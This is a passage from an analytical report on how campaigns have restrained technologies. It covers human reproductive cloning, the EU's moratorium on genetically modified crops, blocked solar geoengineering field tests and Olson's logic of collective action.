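### Why there is no known cloned child

Greely, a Stanford law professor, is mystified that nobody even says they are trying to clone a human, when several people said so in the years just after Dolly. He is less surprised that nobody has succeeded.

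Law can be only part of the answer. Many countries have never banned reproductive cloning, and Clonaid's move to the Bahamas shows how easily a determined group can leave a country that objects. The law probably has more effect on skilled scientists, who could lose their careers. Harvard's stem cell researchers needed approval from eight boards and committees at five institutions before they could try research cloning, and one condition was that they make no babies. China imprisoned He Jiankui for producing the first gene-edited babies.

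Moral disapproval also matters most among these scientists. A billionaire may not care what bioethicists think, but he would have to hire someone who could do the work, and few people can. But He Jiankui went ahead even though many of his colleagues were bound to condemn him. Since it takes only one such person, disapproval could explain a complete absence of attempts only if almost everyone with the skills shared it.

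The medical danger is a stronger explanation. At the success rate of the 2018 monkey cloning, each live birth would take about 40 embryos and three pregnancies, two of which would fail. The eggs would not cost much. Advanced Cell Technology, a Massachusetts company that attempted research cloning in 2001, used 41 eggs from seven women and paid each woman $3,000 to $5,000. At that rate, 40 eggs would cost at most about $35,000, although many more would be needed because most eggs never become usable embryos. It would be much harder to find doctors and surrogate mothers who would accept repeated miscarriages and a serious chance of an abnormal child. Johnson and Williams note that the procedure frequently results in abnormal development in animals.

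Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?* quotes Greely as seeing "no good reason" to make a human clone. A clone of someone who had died would be a baby with its own upbringing, not the person the parents had lost. Infertile couples usually have other options. Even research cloning lost much of its appeal once scientists could make similar stem cells without eggs or embryos. Still, companies sell cloned dogs and polo ponies, so some people will pay for a copy. Greely points out that there are also still grieving parents and vain billionaires who might want a human clone.

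Danger and weak demand together probably explain most of the absence of known human clones, since few people would run such a risk for something they only slightly want. Law and disapproval discourage those few, and keep clinics from making the procedure safe through practice. None of this can be proved from the record, partly because a secret clone would look like any other child.

### Applying the five questions

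Almost all countries with a cloning ban forbid implanting a cloned embryo, but they differ on whether to allow cloning embryos for research. The United States federal government bans neither practice but does not fund them.

The ban on human reproductive cloning is binding in countries that have criminal laws against it or have ratified the European protocol. The UN declaration is not binding, and the FDA's claim to authority over cloning has a doubtful legal basis. A person who wanted to clone a child could look for a country with no law against it.

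Some of the bans are more than 25 years old, but for most of that time nobody could have broken them successfully. It makes more sense to count the 13 years since 2013, when scientists first made usable cloned human embryos, or the roughly eight years since 2018, when they first cloned monkeys.

The restriction has faced more pressure from changes of government than from technology or money. In 2009, President Barack Obama loosened his predecessor's rules on funding stem cell research but called cloning to produce children "profoundly wrong". No serious investor is known to have funded an attempt to clone a baby, and the technique is still too dangerous to offer to patients.

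Even without a campaign, human reproductive cloning would almost certainly have been absent until 2013. Since then it would probably have been absent in most countries, though the campaign may have prevented a few reckless attempts. If cloning monkeys from adult cells became about as safe as ordinary fertility treatment, the medical objection would largely disappear, and a willing clinic in a country without a ban would face only moral disapproval.

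## Withholding market approval: genetically modified crops in Europe

Unlike opponents of human cloning, who faced hardly anyone making money from it, opponents of genetically modified crops in Europe faced companies with finished products and permission to sell some of them. A modified crop is a plant that scientists have inserted genes into, usually so that it survives a weedkiller or kills the insects that eat it. American farmers had grown such crops commercially since the mid-1990s, but in 2001 the European Union had less than 0.4 per cent of the world's land under modified crops, while the United States, Argentina, Canada and China together had 99 per cent. These figures come from the American submission in WTO's *European Communities* (2006), the report of a World Trade Organization panel on a dispute over the crops.

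The campaign was therefore anticipatory for European farming. For food it was only partly anticipatory, because European shops already sold products with imported modified ingredients. For animal feed, campaigners were trying to interrupt a trade that had begun in 1996. The restriction had different results in each market.

### How a minority could stop an approval

Companies needed permission before they could sell a modified crop anywhere in the EU. Canada, one of the countries that brought the trade dispute, summarised the procedure for the panel:

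1. The company applies to the authority in the member state where it wants to sell the crop first.
2. That authority assesses the crop and reports to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which passes the report to the other member states.
3. If the report is favourable and nobody objects, the authority gives its consent.
4. If a member state or the Commission objects, the Commission has to decide. It usually asks a scientific committee for an opinion, then puts a proposal to a committee of officials from the member states.
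5. If the officials do not back the proposal, the Commission must send it "without delay" to the Council, where government ministers vote.
6. The ministers can adopt or reject the proposal. If they do neither within three months, the Commission must adopt it.

A single objection could thus turn a technical assessment into a vote among governments. Officials and ministers both voted by qualified majority, with more votes for larger countries. In 1999 the fifteen member states had 87 votes and a proposal needed 62, so any group with 26 votes could stop it. An abstention had the same effect as a vote against. France and Italy had ten votes each, Greece five, Denmark three and Luxembourg two. Together these five had 30 votes, but if either France or Italy had dropped out, the other four would have had only 20.

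Under the rules, a blocking group of countries could only delay a crop, because the Commission had to approve it once the ministers were deadlocked for three months. Canada complained that when the officials failed to agree, the Commission did not send the case to the ministers, so the three months never started. The blocking countries therefore relied on the Commission's reluctance to force a crop on governments that did not want it.

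### National bans on approved crops

Governments could also provisionally ban a crop that the EU had already approved, under a safeguard clause that required "justifiable reasons" to think the crop was a risk to health or the environment. Austria and Luxembourg imposed the first bans in 1997, and France and Greece followed in 1998. By the time of the trade dispute, six countries had a total of nine such bans.

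The clause was useful to governments that had failed to prevent approval. EU approval covered every member state, including those where the crops were most unpopular, and opposition was rising after several food scares. A ban took effect at once, and a legal challenge to it could take years.

The bans also carried little risk for the governments that imposed them. In 1999 the EU's top scientific committee found no new evidence to support Austria's ban on two kinds of maize. But in December Mann (1999) reported for Reuters that the Commission was unlikely to take Austria or the other countries to court soon. According to the American submission, EU scientific committees considered and rejected the information behind all nine bans. Governments could see that their neighbours had banned crops on weak evidence without being penalised. The Commission had less reason to push for a new crop's approval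 if several countries would promptly ban it.

### The declaration of June 1999

When environment ministers met in Luxembourg on 24 and 25 June 1999, the Commission had granted no new approvals for more than a year, and 11 applications were waiting (Castle, 1999, *EU agrees on tougher GM food control*). France wanted a formal moratorium, but Britain objected that this would be illegal, and the ministers rejected it after 20 hours of negotiation. A diplomat told Castle that there would be a moratorium anyway, but that governments could hardly announce they would not apply the law.

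France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg then issued their own statement. Its text appears in *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), a paper from the Danish parliament's European affairs committee (Europaudvalget). The five governments asked for rules on labelling and on traceability, which means keeping records of a crop's path from the farm to the shop. Until they had those rules, they would take steps to have "any new authorisations for growing and placing on the market suspended". They appealed to the precautionary principle, the idea that a government may act against a possible serious harm before scientists have proved it.

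Seven more countries, including Germany and Spain, signed a milder statement that they intended to authorise no modified crop until someone had demonstrated that it did not harm health or the environment. Only Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither text.

None of this was law. Germany's environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, called the result a de facto moratorium, "though legally-speaking we cannot call it that", according to Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999). In *European bioindustries call for a transparent approval system for genetically modified products* (1999), the trade body EuropaBio welcomed the ministers' decision not to introduce a moratorium but deplored the statement by the countries that meant to block approvals.

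The declaration made public a halt that had already begun, and set a condition for ending it. A Commission spokesman told The Independent that it would "underline what is current practice", since new products lacked a sufficient majority. Companies now knew that no application was likely to succeed until the new rules were in force, which Castle expected to take until about 2002.

France led the calls for a moratorium while the Commission was reviewing French requests to approve modified crops, and Italy was in a similar position. Ritt Bjerregaard, the environment commissioner, wrote to ask whether these countries meant to withdraw their requests, according to *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy*, an item from CORDIS, the EU's research news service. At least some governments seem to have been responding more to public opinion than to a settled view of the danger.

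### The supermarkets' withdrawal

A food company needs shops to stock its product as well as a government to approve it. The British frozen-food chain Iceland abandoned genetically modified ingredients in March 1998, and other major European supermarkets and manufacturers followed in the spring of 1999. Harrison attributes this largely to campaigners such as Friends of the Earth, who pressured the chains with leaflets and media coverage.

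A supermarket can drop an ingredient much more easily than a government can ban it, because the supermarket does not need to produce scientific evidence and WTO rules apply only to governments. Supermarkets also gave up little by dropping genetically modified ingredients, which were slightly cheaper but offered shoppers no noticeable benefit. Once one chain had advertised itself as free of them, its rivals had to worry about losing customers.

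The Sentience Institute, which studies social change, finds that campaigners affect the adoption of a technology more easily when buyers in the supply chain have more power than sellers. European food manufacturers, for example, depended on a fairly small number of large retail chains, so a campaign that persuaded those chains could close much of the market without changing the law.

Harrison warns against giving the supermarkets too much credit for the moratorium, because governments began banning genetically modified crops in 1997, before the first chain acted. The supermarkets' decisions probably showed politicians that shoppers did not want the products. Those decisions did not depend on the moratorium, so they could remain in place after it ended.

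### New rules and the end of the moratorium

At the June 1999 meeting, ministers agreed on changes to the approval law. Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament, gives the minister Michael Meacher's account. Authorities would have to assess delayed and indirect effects as well as immediate ones. Companies would have to monitor crops after they went on sale, and a first approval would last no more than ten years. The changes also gave member states more say in the committee of officials. Meacher argued that clear timetables would help companies too, by letting them plan their investments.

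Separate laws on labelling and traceability followed in 2003. Manufacturers had to label food made from modified crops, but not food that contained only small accidental traces. Meat, milk and eggs from animals given modified feed needed no label. Shoppers could therefore avoid modified soya in biscuits but could not tell whether pork came from pigs fed on it.

Approvals resumed in 2004. Governments were still divided, but the Commission now completed the last step of the procedure itself when ministers failed to agree. It has been much more willing to do this for imported food and feed than for crops to be grown in Europe.

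### The ruling of 2006

In May 2003 three exporting countries, the United States, Canada and Argentina, complained to the World Trade Organization about the moratorium, delays to particular products and the national bans. The EU denied that a moratorium existed. Howse and Horn, in *European Communities*, describe the case as the most challenging test the WTO's dispute system had faced, partly because the panel had to consider how far science should limit regulation in a politically charged field.

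The panel mostly found for the exporters, but on narrow grounds. According to WTO (2006), it decided that a general de facto moratorium was in effect from June 1999 to August 2003. The complainants dated the start to October 1998. The panel was established in August 2003, so that date does not show when the moratorium ended. The panel found undue delay in 24 of the 27 applications it examined. It also found that none of the national bans was based on a proper risk assessment.

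The exporters lost most of their other arguments about the moratorium, including the claim that the EU had broken the rule against arbitrary differences in how strictly it treated similar risks. The panel also declined to decide whether the precautionary principle is a general rule of international law.

A WTO panel ruled that the EU had broken trade law by taking too long to decide applications for genetically modified crops. The EU could comply by deciding them within a reasonable time, and the panel did not order it to approve any crop. *European Communities—Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (Bodansky and Lester, 2007) records that nobody appealed and that the WTO adopted the ruling in November 2006. In 2025, the US Trade Representative's web page *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* still listed the dispute as pending.

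National bans also stayed in place after the ruling. The French president elected in 2012 kept his predecessor's ban on growing modified maize, although French courts had twice found the ban illegal.

### The opt-out of 2015

In 2015 the EU gave governments a legally safer way to ban the growing of genetically modified crops, which several were already doing. Under Directive (EU) 2015/412, a government can ask a company to exclude the country's territory from an application to grow a crop. If the company refuses, the government can still ban the crop there for reasons such as farm policy, land use or economic effects. It does not have to claim a new danger to health or the environment, as scientific committees and courts had repeatedly rejected such claims. Most member states soon used the opt-out, some for only part of their territory. The opt-out covers only growing, so a country that uses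 it still has to admit approved food and feed.

The Commission had hoped that governments would stop blocking crops for other countries once they could keep them out of their own, but they had no obligation to change their votes. Mampuys, whose doctoral thesis has a chapter on the directive, considers its success limited.

In 2023, Harrison counted only one modified crop growing in Europe, a maize that resists stem-boring caterpillars, and put Europe's share of the world's modified crops at 0.05 per cent. Nearly all of this maize grows in Spain, with a little in Portugal. European farmers grew about 0.1 million hectares of modified crops in 2018, against more than 70 million in the United States. Meanwhile, European livestock farmers have continued to import tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year, most of it modified.

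### Explaining the European halt

Harrison gives protest much of the credit for the moratorium, partly because of his survey of six historians. Opposition to the crops rose quickly between 1996 and 1999, while campaigners adopted more forceful tactics, including destroying test crops. He also thinks European campaigners had two advantages over American ones: they had allies in several governments, and the EU's decentralised system meant they only had to persuade a few countries. Those countries could ban crops at home and then vote against them in Brussels. The survey is small, though, and the historians could agree that protest mattered without being able to say how much.

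Other scholars see protest as partly a result of what governments did. O'Brien's *If You Plant It, They Will Come* compares Britain with New Zealand and finds a clear link between the pattern of protest and the way the state managed the technology. British protest peaked in 1999 and declined as the government stepped back from commercial growing. In New Zealand, protest grew in the early 2000s as opponents tried to make a temporary moratorium permanent. After they failed, active protest collapsed.

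O'Brien's comparison does not rule out an effect of protest, since protest may be why the British government stepped back. But the New Zealand case is a useful test of Harrison's argument, because campaigners there could not keep a moratorium that was already in force, even though protest was rising.

In *The Emergence of a European Public* (2022), Franz Seifert, an Austrian political scientist, describes earlier disputes over biotechnology as a string of unrelated national conflicts. *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public* (Seifert, 2006) explains that controversies broke out in several countries almost at once in the late 1990s. In later work on the movement, Seifert (2017) still finds that most of the action took place within nation states.

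This timing mattered because, under the voting rules, opponents needed 26 votes at once to block approval. If the controversy had peaked in France in 1995 and in Italy in 2000, they would have had about ten votes each time, too few to block anything. A good explanation therefore has to include something that affected many countries at the same time. One candidate is the first shipments of modified crops. Another is BSE, or mad cow disease, which according to O'Brien damaged trust in the British state.

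Green parties in government are also part of the explanation. In June 1999 the environment ministers of France and Italy were Greens, and those two countries supplied 20 of the blocking group's 30 votes. Trittin was also a Green. But the governments of Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg included no Greens, and neither did that of Austria, which had banned two kinds of maize. Green ministers may well have been necessary to assemble the blocking group in 1999, but opposition to the crops went far beyond their parties.

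The exporters suspected protectionism, pointing out that the moratorium mainly hurt foreign producers because Europeans grew so few modified crops. Harrison disagrees that environmentalists had formed an alliance with protectionists, and says the farmers who joined the campaign had important motives besides money. Protection of farmers is also a poor explanation on its own because soya imports continued. The panel did not settle the question, since it was ruling on obligations under a trade agreement, not on why governments had acted.

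### Growing, eating and importing

The five questions give different answers for each use of the crops:

| Question | Growing in Europe | Food in shops | Imported feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden? | All crops without EU approval, and in many countries the approved maize too | Only unapproved products, but approved ones need a label | Only unapproved varieties |
| How binding is it? | EU law, plus national opt-outs that each government can reverse | Law for approval and labels, but shops choose what to stock | EU law |
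| How long has it held? | More than 25 years, with very little growing throughout | Since 1998 or 1999 in most large chains | New approvals stopped for about five years, but imports of approved soya continued |
| Has anything tested it? | Yes: working crops, willing sellers, a trade ruling and many changes of government | Partly: shops could have reversed their decision at any time | Yes, and the demand for cheap feed prevailed |
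| Would the crops have been absent anyway? | Probably not | Probably not | They are not absent |

Europe's restriction on growing genetically modified crops comes nearest to being a lasting one. It has lasted even though the technology works, companies have wanted to sell it for three decades, and governments have changed many times in every member state. Spain is the best evidence that the crops would otherwise have spread, because farmers there chose the modified maize when they could. It is less clear how far the crops would have spread, since the maize is worth its extra cost only where caterpillars are a serious pest, and many European farmers do not have that problem. The restriction may also become narrower, since a 2018 court ruling and a 2026 law on gene editing both concern which plants the rules cover.

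European law restricts modified food much less than its near-absence from shops suggests. Supermarkets may sell any approved product with a label, but most choose not to. They have kept to this because no single chain has much to gain by changing first. A modified food that was clearly cheaper or better would test their decision more than any product has so far.

Campaigners did not win a lasting restriction on genetically modified feed. Livestock farmers already used imported soya and would have had to pay more for a substitute, while shoppers could not see the difference in the meat. Governments that refused to let their farmers grow modified crops have continued to let them buy imported ones for feed.

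## Stopping field tests: solar geoengineering

Opponents of solar geoengineering have tried to stop the first outdoor tests, an earlier stage than that targeted by campaigners against genetically modified crops, who mostly fought over market approval. Three of the best-known tests ended after opponents objected: SPICE in Britain, SCoPEx in Sweden and a cloud-brightening test in California. Their opposition has led to very few laws. By late 2026, a British public agency was paying for new outdoor tests, and one company had raised $75 million to develop the technology.

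### Two ways to reflect sunlight

Stratospheric aerosol injection means releasing reflective particles high in the atmosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. Sulphur particles fall out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks but typically last 12 to 18 months in the stratosphere (Roberts 2026, *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*). Lasting cooling would therefore require replacing them continually. If the injections stopped suddenly after decades, the warming the particles had hidden would return quickly, an effect researchers call termination shock.

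Lazard (2026) writes in *Planetary Power* that climate models consistently project that injection could start to lower the average global temperature within months. But the cooling would be uneven and would alter rainfall, and for some regions the models differ on whether rainfall would increase or decrease.

In marine cloud brightening, a machine on a ship or barge sprays tiny particles of sea salt into low clouds. Water condenses on the salt, so the cloud has more and smaller droplets and reflects more sunlight. The effect is local and fades within days.

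The disputed tests were tiny compared with full use of either method. The test figures below come from SRM360, an information site on sunlight reflection, and from Poulin, in *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. The last row gives a natural comparison.

| Test or event | Material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| SPICE (planned) | Water | Whatever a pump could send up a one-kilometre hose |
| SCoPEx, first flight (planned) | None | Zero |
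| SCoPEx, later flights (planned) | Mainly calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk | 100 grams to 2 kilograms |
| Alameda | Sea salt | A plume that scientists measured over 250 metres |
| Make Sunsets, total disclosed in 2025 | Sulphur dioxide | About 0.1 tons |
| Eruption of Mount Pinatubo, 1991 | Sulphur dioxide | Roughly 15 million tonnes |

The eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the Earth by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. It released more than seven billion times the mass of the largest SCoPEx release. Some residents of Alameda worried about breathing the spray, but opponents were otherwise mainly concerned about what the tests might lead to.

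### SPICE and the patent

SPICE, a publicly funded project by four British universities, began in 2010. According to SRM360's *SPICE*, the team planned to hang a kilometre-long hose from a tethered balloon and pump water up it. A much longer hose might one day have carried particles to the stratosphere.

Either the research councils that paid for the test or the researchers could have stopped it. According to Harrison, the project announced the test in mid-September 2011 and postponed it on 26 September to allow more discussion with the public. Later that day the ETC Group, a campaign organisation, published an open letter against the test, and more than 50 organisations eventually signed it. The letter came too late to cause the postponement, but Harrison thinks the expectation of such opposition was part of the reason.

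Matthew Watson, who led SPICE, cancelled the outdoor test in 2012. He gave two reasons: countries had not agreed on rules for such research, and two team members had applied for a patent on the hose system before the project began. Their colleagues learned of the application about a year into the project and feared that someone would profit from it. The patent would have been a serious problem even if nobody had protested, so SPICE is fairly weak evidence of what campaigners can do.

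### SCoPEx and the Saami Council

Harvard researchers first proposed SCoPEx in 2014. A balloon would lift a gondola with propellers and instruments, release a small plume of particles, then measure how they mixed and spread. According to SRM360's *SCoPEx*, the purpose was to improve computer simulations.

The team scheduled its first flight for June 2021 from Esrange, a launch site near Kiruna in northern Sweden. It would have tested only the equipment. The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation, which runs the site, promised in its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021), dated 7 March, that no material would be released. The company also said that the flight needed a favourable recommendation from the project's advisory committee, after which the company would make the final decision.

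In a letter to the Swedish government on 8 February, published by Geoengineering Monitor, campaigners argued that the equipment test was not harmless because its stated purpose was to prepare for releasing particles later. In late February the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Sámi people of northern Europe, wrote to the advisory committee with Swedish environmental groups. Their *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* warned of catastrophic risks from the technology, objected that nobody had consulted the Sámi or Swedish society, and demanded that the flight be cancelled.

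The Sámi had learned of the plan from the Indigenous Environmental Network, a campaign group, and not from Harvard, according to *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), a study of the dispute. The study says indigenous organisations tend to refuse early when in doubt because they have found that money already spent on a project becomes an argument for finishing it. Indigenous people have often lost these later arguments, and their experience is an example of Collingridge's dilemma.

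The Saami Council had no formal veto, but the company and the advisory committee did, and both acted on 31 March 2021. The company called off the June flight, noting that scientists were divided over geoengineering. AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) reports that the advisory committee recommended that the project consult people in Sweden before doing any research there. The committee expected a delay until 2022.

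Some later accounts get these events wrong. Harrison dates the Saami letter to February 2022, but it was sent in February 2021. SRM360 attributes the cancellation to the Swedish government, but the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation announced the decision as its own.

The flight never took place. More than 30 indigenous organisations joined the Saami Council in another letter asking Harvard to drop the project altogether, and Harvard ended it in March 2024. David Keith, one of its leaders, told The Harvard Crimson that critical news coverage and pressure from activists had made it harder to proceed. He had left for the University of Chicago in 2023. Protest was probably the main reason for the 2021 cancellation, but the project's end in 2024 may have had several causes.

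### Alameda's city council

The University of Washington team behind the California test avoided announcing it widely because they feared a public backlash, according to Scientific American's *Geoengineering Test Quietly Launches Salt Crystals into Atmosphere*. In spring 2024 they began spraying salt water from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, on San Francisco Bay. They wanted to test whether their machine, which had taken about a decade to develop, could make salt particles of the right size outdoors.

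Alameda's city council learned of the project from *The New York Times*. Some residents raised safety concerns, opponents of all outdoor tests also objected, and the team paused the work. Consultants hired by the city judged the spraying safe. According to SRM360's *UW Marine Cloud Brightening*, the council nevertheless refused on 4 June 2024 to allow it under the museum's operating permit. Poulin dates the decision to May and reports that the vote was unanimous and that the university had not announced plans to resume outdoor tests.

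The council could stop the test without a law on geoengineering because it already controlled what the museum could do on the site. The secrecy also gave the council reason to be annoyed, regardless of whether the salt was safe.

### Tests that went ahead

SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments Tracker* lists 14 projects, including SPICE, SCoPEx and Alameda. The best-known comparison across cases is *Taking it outside* (2022), by Low, Baum and Sovacool, which examines social opposition to 21 early experiments in climate intervention, including both carbon removal and sunlight reflection. It is more informative than a list of cancelled tests because it also covers tests that went ahead.

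One of those was a cloud-brightening experiment at Australia's Great Barrier Reef, where researchers have sprayed salt water from a barge to cool the sea and slow coral bleaching. They first got consent from the local indigenous organisation, which sent an observer. *Dimming the midnight sun?* contrasts this with Harvard's failure to consult the Sámi, and concludes that indigenous peoples have considerable power to grant or deny legitimacy to such research.

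Consent may be only part of the explanation. The Australian test was also part of an effort to protect a reef that people nearby cared about, and the government was paying for most of the programme. Kiruna stood to gain nothing comparable from SCoPEx. Consultation would not have satisfied everyone in Sweden either. Campaigners said in Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight* that the technology posed risks "that community consultation and engagement cannot resolve".

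### Laws, resolutions and announcements

The United Nations moratorium on geoengineering that campaigners often cite is a non-binding decision adopted in 2010 by the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which the United States has never joined. The decision invites governments to consider allowing no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis for it. It makes an exception for small scientific studies in a controlled setting, but it is unclear whether a balloon in the open air counts as one. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) adds that the decision does not explicitly prohibit small commercial research.

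A 2013 amendment to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, would be binding if it took effect, but two-thirds of the treaty's parties must first accept it, and only a handful have. The amendment covers material placed in the sea, so it would not apply to a balloon in the stratosphere.

Governments have failed to agree on anything stronger. Lazard counts two proposed resolutions on sunlight reflection at the UN Environment Assembly, neither of which passed. Switzerland led both attempts. The 2019 proposal asked for an assessment of the technology, and the original 2024 proposal asked for a group of experts to study it. Several African countries wanted the 2024 text to rule out use of the technology.

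Academics proposed a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement in 2022, but no such treaty exists. The proposal's website lists five commitments for governments: no public funding, no outdoor experiments, no patents, no deployment and no support in international bodies. Hundreds of researchers have signed the proposal. Church (2026), in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire*, reports backing from African ministers and growing support among small Pacific island states. Church, who campaigns against geoengineering for the Center for International Environmental Law, also welcomes the April 2026 call by the Council of the European Union for a moratorium on deployment, though the Council did not call for an end to small tests.

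In January 2023, after the American start-up Make Sunsets had released sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico, the Mexican government announced that it intended to prohibit solar geoengineering. Harrison describes this announcement as a ban on experiments, while Poulin more carefully calls it an intention. The announcement led Make Sunsets to move its launches to the United States.

The clearest prohibitions are in American state law. Tennessee passed the first in 2024, and at least two other states, Florida and Louisiana, followed in 2025. Tennessee's law covers releases made with the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather or sunlight. Florida's carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. Some supporters of these laws believe in "chemtrails", the false theory that the trails behind ordinary aircraft are secretly sprayed chemicals. These supporters have little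 in common politically with the Saami Council or Greenpeace.

So far, the states have enforced these laws mainly by collecting information. Florida requires public airports to report aircraft fitted for weather modification, and Louisiana's environment department records reports from residents. No prosecutions were known under any of the three laws by the end of 2025. The laws have had little to stop, since none of the projects described here was planned in those states.

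### Public money, private money and a summit

Britain, where SPICE collapsed, now has the most important public programme. In 2025 its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £57 million to research on cooling the climate. According to Poulin, the money covers 26 projects, most of which involve no outdoor work, and the agency will pay for a limited number of small outdoor experiments where models cannot answer the question. One team plans to send milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere in a balloon's gondola, expose it to the conditions there, and bring it all back.

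Make Sunsets has kept operating without this kind of oversight. It sells "cooling credits" and uses the money, along with venture capital, to launch balloons carrying sulphur dioxide. The US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from the company in April 2025 and said in July that it was aware of the company's activities. Make Sunsets reported further launches as late as February 2026. Most researchers in the field oppose the company, partly because they think it discredits their own work.

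Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023, is much better funded. Hiar (2026) reports in *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* that it has raised $75 million and would use tiny silica particles. The company hopes to profit by selling its system to governments, and it has money to spend on persuading them. In April 2026 it published its own safety principles because hardly any official rules exist.

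Stardust's plans for testing are less clear. IO+ wrote in March 2026 that outdoor experiments might begin in April, but SRM360's *Stardust* cites later reports that the company has no current plans for any. The company had earlier considered flying a modified jet at about 18 kilometres, drawing in stratospheric air and mixing it with the particles on board so that none would escape. Stardust had previously released the kind of white smoke used in air shows. It calls this a check of its measuring equipment, while SRM360 counts it as an outdoor experiment.

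In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for the Global Risk and Stabilization Summit. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field that was becoming more open but still divided over money, governance and deployment. Joshua Elliott of Renaissance Philanthropy, the organisation behind the meeting, said that existing climate policy could no longer deliver a safe future. DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions*, by two participants from a non-profit that works on governance, is more critical. The two noticed pressure from some people to speed up research with fewer constraints, and found few participants from poorer countries, although the organisers had offered to pay for travel.

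### Should anyone block a harmless test?

Opponents object to small tests because they expect them to lead to large ones. In Geoengineering Monitor's *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment*, a coalition of campaign groups says the real aim of such experiments is to make solar geoengineering respectable and prepare for its use. Polluters could then cite it as a reason to delay cutting emissions. Supporters of the Non-Use Agreement add that no existing international body could govern a planetary cooling system fairly.

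Opponents also doubt that people can learn what they most need to know from small tests. Church argues that nobody can test the technology's effects on the climate without using it on a large scale for a long time. A UN Environment Programme working paper of May 2026 also said that small outdoor experiments have fundamental limits, but it still called for more research, which annoyed Church.

Researchers reply that ignorance is the greater danger, because a government might use the technology in an emergency even if no one has studied it. In the interview with Roberts, Dakota Gruener, who runs the research group Reflective, describes a factor-of-two disagreement about basic aerosol physics. That uncertainty could leave a government unsure how much material it needed. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026) argues that any decision on the technology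 would require better measuring tools, which engineered particles could help to build. Kushnir's co-authors include a founder of Stardust, which makes such particles.

Both sides are partly right about the science. A small release can show how particles clump together and spread over a few hours, which bears on the disagreement Gruener describes, but it cannot show what ten years of injections would do to the Indian monsoon. The case for outdoor tests therefore depends on how much of the remaining uncertainty is about the particles rather than the climate.

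When Harvard ended SCoPEx, Keith still thought experiments like it were worth doing. But in *Solar geoengineering has no 'showstopper' risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026), he says that 25 years of research have found no fundamental problem, and that the world needs trusted assessment of existing science much more than new science. If he is right, blocking a small test means losing less knowledge than researchers sometimes suggest.

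Whether small tests make deployment more likely is harder to settle. Heninger's case study for AI Impacts describes three successive barriers: a taboo on publishing papers, opposition to experiments, and opposition to use. The taboo on papers broke in 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen published an article on the subject. Scientists had been producing one or two papers a year, and by 2009 they produced more than 50. The barrier to experiments held longer. Heninger thinks large countries will not use the technology without outdoor tests that measure its risks, so preventing the tests also prevents its use.

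If Heninger is right, targeting field tests is an effective strategy for the campaigners. But he infers his claim from the fact that no country has tried. A government facing famine or flooded cities might decide that climate models and the record of past eruptions were enough to act on. Blocking the tests would then have left it knowing less without preventing deployment.

Blocking tests has also affected who carries them out. Harvard set up an advisory committee for SCoPEx and waited for its recommendation, and the Alameda team stopped when the city objected, but Make Sunsets launched its balloons before dealing with governments. Campaigners had the most influence over the researchers who were most willing to listen, and others may conclude from SCoPEx that asking permission is a mistake.

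### How lasting the halt is

The cancellations of SPICE, SCoPEx and the Alameda test each stopped only one experiment. The state bans are broader but apply only within their states. No international rule clearly prohibits a small test.

Few of the decisions bind anyone for long. The Swedish Space Corporation could accept a similar flight next year, and a new Alameda council could reverse the city's decision. State bans are the most secure restrictions because a legislature would have to repeal them, although nobody has yet had a strong reason to challenge them.

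Universities' informal halt on stratospheric tests dates from about 2011, and Harrison still called it a de facto moratorium in 2023. It never covered everyone. An independent researcher in Britain flew small, secret experiments in 2021 and 2022, and Make Sunsets began its launches in 2022.

The halt on field tests has faced little technological pressure, because nobody has a working system for cooling the planet. It has held up poorly against financial and political pressure. Investors backed Make Sunsets and Stardust despite the campaigners' opposition, and the British government returned to funding outdoor research little more than a decade after SPICE.

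Full deployment would almost certainly not have happened even without a campaign. Heninger gives much of the credit to climate scientists, most of whom opposed the idea, which made research funding hard to get. But the Harvard and Alameda experiments would probably have gone ahead if nobody had objected, since Harvard had a launch site and a date, and the sprayer in Alameda was already running. SPICE might well have failed anyway over its patent.

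## Finding out who already profits

No company was earning money from solar geoengineering when protesters opposed SPICE in 2011 and SCoPEx in 2021. One plausible theory is that this gave them a chance, because a restriction succeeds while nobody depends on a technology and fails once an industry, a profession or a body of users does. If the theory is right, campaigners should act before the first product goes on sale and expect little from acting later.

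### Small groups with large stakes

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few people with a lot to lose often beat a large number with a little to gain. Anyone who lobbies for a shared benefit pays the whole cost of the effort but receives only one share of the result. Lobbying is therefore worth the money to a single member of the group only if

$$\Delta p \times s > c$$

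where $s$ is what that member has at stake, $c$ is the cost, and $\Delta p$ is how far the effort changes the chance of getting the result.

Suppose a ban would cost ten firms $10 million each and save ten million people $20 each. The public would gain $200 million, twice what the firms would lose. Suppose also that $100,000 of lobbying shifts the chance of the ban by five percentage points. That shift is worth $500,000 to each firm and $1 to each member of the public, so a single firm will pay for the lobbying even if the other nine do nothing.

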